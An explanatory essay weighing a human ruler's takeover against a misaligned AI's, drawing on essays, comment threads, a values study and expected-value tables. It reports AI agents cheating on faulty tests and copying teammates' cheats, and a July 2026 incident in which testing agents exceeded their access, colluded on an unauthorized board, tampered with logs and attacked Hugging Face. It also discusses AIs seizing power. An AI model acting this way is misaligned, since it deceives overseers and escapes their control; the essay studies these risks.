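Barnett adds that humans don't try very hard to fill the world with happy beings. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, for example as meat. He expects the owners of aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious workers were more efficient, as it would under a misaligned AI.

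One commenter on Barnett's essay replies that an AI civilization would probably spend far more time working than enjoying the results, and that fear and stress might be useful to intelligent workers, so AIs that make paperclips could be conscious and miserable. Another says people should align AI anyway, because humanity could still hand the universe to other minds later if that turned out to be better. Barnett answers that this gives special weight to human values for no good reason.

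Barnett's argument is about humanity in general, and a particular ruler could be much better or worse. But it undermines the idea that human control would by itself produce many happy beings. Barnett accepts that the argument doesn't make extinction any less bad for people alive now, and he thinks extinction would be bad mainly because they would all die. Someone who cares most about present people should therefore prefer a dictator who spares most of them to an AI that kills everyone.

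An AI's values might also be strange to us, but that danger isn't unique to AI. Forethought, writing about AIs that pursue the good, notes that human values will probably change enormously over long periods too. A ruler who lived for a million years could end up wanting things that would baffle everyone he governs now.

### The human and the AI that would take over

In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson expects human-level AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Today's models seem to him more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, but developers can try to reward only kindness, and they can watch an AI's behaviour much more closely than parents can watch a child's.

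But typical people don't take over the world, and a typical AI might not either. So Davidson compares the kind of human who would seize power with the kind of AI that would, which can reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores for values follow a bell curve averaging 0 for humans and 1 for AIs. The AIs' curve is three times as wide (a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1) because nobody knows how AIs will turn out. If only those who score below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, so the AIs that take over have worse values even though AIs score higher on average.

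Davidson argues, however, that whether an AI seizes power depends less on how good its aims are than on whether it respects the law and lets people correct it. Even an AI that wanted to end poverty might take over if it thought it would run the world better than we do. A takeover would therefore show that training had failed to make the AI cooperative, but it would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad. For example, suppose half of all powerful AIs have fairly good aims and each have a 5 percent chance of seizing power, while the others each have a 20 percent chance. One in five of the AIs that take over would then have fairly good aims.

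Davidson expects seizing power to select strongly for bad character in humans. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and he thinks the person who took over would probably be self-obsessed and callous. A human might also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, whereas an AI that only wanted paperclips would have no reason to torture anyone. He also thinks a human is more likely than an AI to make disastrous mistakes, though a ruler who followed his AI's advice could avoid some of them.

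Davidson also gave reasons to prefer the human. We know most people like friendship, games and love, and a ruler with everything he needs has less reason to mistreat others. Future AIs may learn mainly from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward speed and efficiency far more often than kindness. An AI that cared only about efficiency might waste most of the future. Overall, Davidson leaned towards preferring the AI, even after accounting for its takeover.

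Several commenters reject his starting point. One thinks he is right only if aligning AI turns out to be easy. Another says that a highly capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, so its kindness there shouldn't reassure anyone. A third compares a chatbot to an alien that is nice to us because it knows we would otherwise kill it. Someone replies that if an AI plays a kind character in every relevant situation, then it is kind. But the relevant situation here is one where the AI has taken over the world, and nobody has seen how it behaves then.

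Other commenters say people could recover more easily from a human takeover than from a takeover by a misaligned AI. A dictator can die or change his mind, and he probably wants other people around to love or fear him. One reply is that he would ask his superintelligence how to make his power permanent. Another commenter suspects that if Hitler could have replaced people with AIs he preferred, he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. The first side answers that even then the survivors would have some chance of a better future, which extinction would rule out.

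According to one comment, alignment work can only change the outcome when the AI would otherwise have been almost aligned. An AI that just missed being aligned is more likely than most misaligned AIs to keep some human values, which makes it less likely that its values would be worse than an autocrat's.

### What actual models do

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure what language models value. They asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then gave the outcomes the scores that best predicted its choices. More capable models chose more consistently, which suggests their answers weren't just random. By this measure, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American.

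Nobody intended GPT-4o to have those preferences, so the study supports the worry that training produces values a model's designers didn't choose. But the values are recognizable, since they concern lives, countries and well-being, and many people also care more about some nationalities than others. The model was also answering hypothetical questions with nothing at stake, so its answers may not predict what it would do with power.

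Other evidence comes from 17 experiments in which AI agents could cheat, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade, but they could instead submit honest code or report the fault. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could look at a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

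The agents had the same training and the same rule against cheating in both cases. In their written reasoning, they often justified copying the cheat by saying it had been accepted earlier. It may therefore be a mistake to consider a model's values without considering what the agents around it are doing. Vaid notes that people also break rules more readily when they see others get away with it. A superintelligence might consist of millions of cooperating agents, and its behaviour could depend on which habits spread among them.

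The results also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Agents cheated much less after an honest agent posted a warning, and in large networks of agents that had seen cheating on one problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. So it may be as misleading to generalize about the values of AIs as about those of rulers. Cheating on a broken test is also a minor offence, and is weak evidence of how an agent would use a galaxy's resources.

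A far more serious case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which required them to break into programs through particular weaknesses. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) summarizes an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used an unauthorized message board, and METR found that about 700 joined the attack.

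The agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. This fits the standard view uncomfortably well, because they wanted a good result and didn't much care what the people who set the test would think of their methods. A superintelligence with the same motive might turn the galaxy into equipment for protecting its score.

But the agents also showed some human-like concerns. According to comments on *Brief independent investigation*, agents that thought they had already spoiled their own chances took risks to help the others, and some wrote about honour and fairness. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another helped with the attack but vetoed a plan to trick people. It is hard to know how much of this reflects lasting values, because the agents had learned from human writing, in which people often talk about honour.

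The setting also encouraged cheating. The investigators estimated that agents could not solve 30 to 40 percent of the programs in the intended way, and the test instructions were to hack. The inquiry focused on a single week, and the investigators had no access to the model behind most of the activity. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the records, and it tended to excuse the agents' behavior. So far, much less is known about why the agents acted as they did than about what they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to study what motives lie behind such incidents and how training produced them.

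None of these studies shows what a model would want after long reflection. The optimist's comparison is therefore lopsided, because it judges the ruler's values after centuries of thought but the AI's by the aims it starts with. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka lets both reflect, and doubts that a dictator's extrapolated volition would be worse than that of Claude or ChatGPT left to develop without human supervision. He adds that the current models have a decent chance of handing the future back to humans. One commenter would rather entrust the future to an AI whose makers had tried to give it a virtuous character. Nobody has evidence that could settle this. If reflection leads every mind to moral truth, the AI has as good a chance as the ruler of reaching it. If the result depends on starting values, what matters is how much of our values an AI absorbs from us.

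### Putting numbers on the comparison

An invented example shows which of these uncertainties matter most. In it, the best achievable future is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0. The ruler has a 15 percent chance of becoming wise or generous enough to create a future worth 0.6. He is much more likely to create one worth 0.05, with contented subjects on a few planets and monuments on the rest. He also has a 2 percent chance of creating a future worth −3, with hells that grow with the population. The misaligned AI has a 20 percent chance of having absorbed enough human values to create a future worth 0.3, and otherwise creates nothing of value.

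| Outcome | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler: very good future | 15% | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Ruler: mediocre future | 83% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Ruler: cruel future | 2% | −3 | −0.06 |
| **Ruler: total** | | | **0.07** |
| AI: partly good aims | 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| AI: worthless aims | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| **AI: total** | | | **0.06** |

The ruler comes out only slightly ahead, even though the AI creates nothing in four cases out of five. But if the chance of cruelty is 4 percent instead of 2, and the mediocre future is 2 percentage points less likely, the ruler's total falls to about 0.01. The ruler's and the AI's totals are equal when the chance of cruelty is about 2.4 percent. Guesses about the share of people who would stay cruel after reflection range from 1 to 50 percent, so nobody can say whether a given ruler's chance is above or below 2.4 percent.

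Other changes matter nearly as much:

| Change from the first example | Ruler | AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Cruel future has a 4% chance | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Cruel future is worth −1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Very good future has a 30% chance | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| AI has a 30% chance of partly good aims | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| AI has a 1% chance of a future worth −3 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The last row matters because an AI could cause suffering without being cruel. If pain were an efficient way to control workers, an AI that didn't care about them might create enormous numbers of workers who feel pain.

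Habryka guesses there is a 3 percent chance that Putin has an active taste for torture, which is above the break-even point. If that taste always led to a hell on this scale, Putin's total would be 0.04, which is worse than the AI's. But Habryka is much more hopeful about the other 97 percent. If the very good future had a 60 percent chance, Putin's total would be about 0.29, nearly five times the AI's. The disagreement is therefore about both how rare cruelty is and whether an ordinary ruler would do much good. Sceptics can doubt that an ordinary ruler would do much good without thinking that many rulers are sadists.

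The example also assumes that people can add up happiness and suffering on one scale. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering would ignore the ruler's good outcomes and ask only whether he or the AI was more likely to cause such suffering. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would ask which was more likely to let them live.

### Racing against an autocracy

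If a ruler's future is much better than a misaligned AI's, a democracy should not take large risks with alignment just to beat him to superintelligence. Habryka takes this view of the race with China, which he thinks is "much better to be won by someone, rather than no one". He also worries about rewarding whoever races hardest, but that worry applies only to people who made disaster more likely on their way to power. It wouldn't apply to a ruler who ended up with a superintelligence through nobody's particular fault.

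Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) puts more weight on who wins and calls for democracies to outpace autocracies. On this view, racing makes sense if an autocrat's victory would be bad enough to justify some extra risk of a misaligned AI.

Suppose a future run by a democracy is worth 0.3 on the same scale. As before, racing carries a 20 percent risk of a misaligned AI, while slowing down carries a 10 percent risk of one and a 30 percent chance that an autocrat wins. If the autocrat's future is worth 0.07 and the misaligned AI's 0.06, racing is worth about 0.25 and slowing down about 0.21. If the autocrat's future is worth 0.29, as it was with the more hopeful numbers, slowing down is worth about 0.27 and becomes the better choice.

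If the autocrat and the AI are about equally bad, a democracy should choose whichever policy makes it least likely that either wins. In this example, that combined risk is 20 percent with racing and 40 percent with slowing down, so racing is better. But if slowing down gave the autocrat only a 5 percent chance, its combined risk would be 15 percent, and slowing down would be better even if the autocrat's future were nearly worthless.

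The United States and China will probably both build superintelligence, according to a commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 discussion of whether the Chinese Communist Party would use such a system worse than the United States government would. The choice is therefore rarely between an American superintelligence and a Chinese one. Racing might mean that China gets there 6 to 12 months after the United States instead of 3 to 6. Whether those extra months are worth a higher risk of misalignment depends on what the leading country could do with them. Spending them on safety might reduce the risk, but a country that felt its rival close behind might not dare to.

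Winning the race doesn't guarantee a democratic future either, because a president or a company's chief executive might use an early system to seize power and become an autocrat. The same commenter thinks American courts, voters and newspapers could help stop this. Those checks take time to work, and a hurried race gives them less time.

An autocrat could also steal the winner's system. One commenter on Davidson's essay points out that anyone able and willing to break into a leading AI company is unlikely to be a typical person, so Davidson's worry about the kind of human who takes over also applies to thieves. The commenter concludes that companies should protect their models much better. Better security would hinder both theft and the escape of a misaligned AI, so people can support it whichever they fear more.
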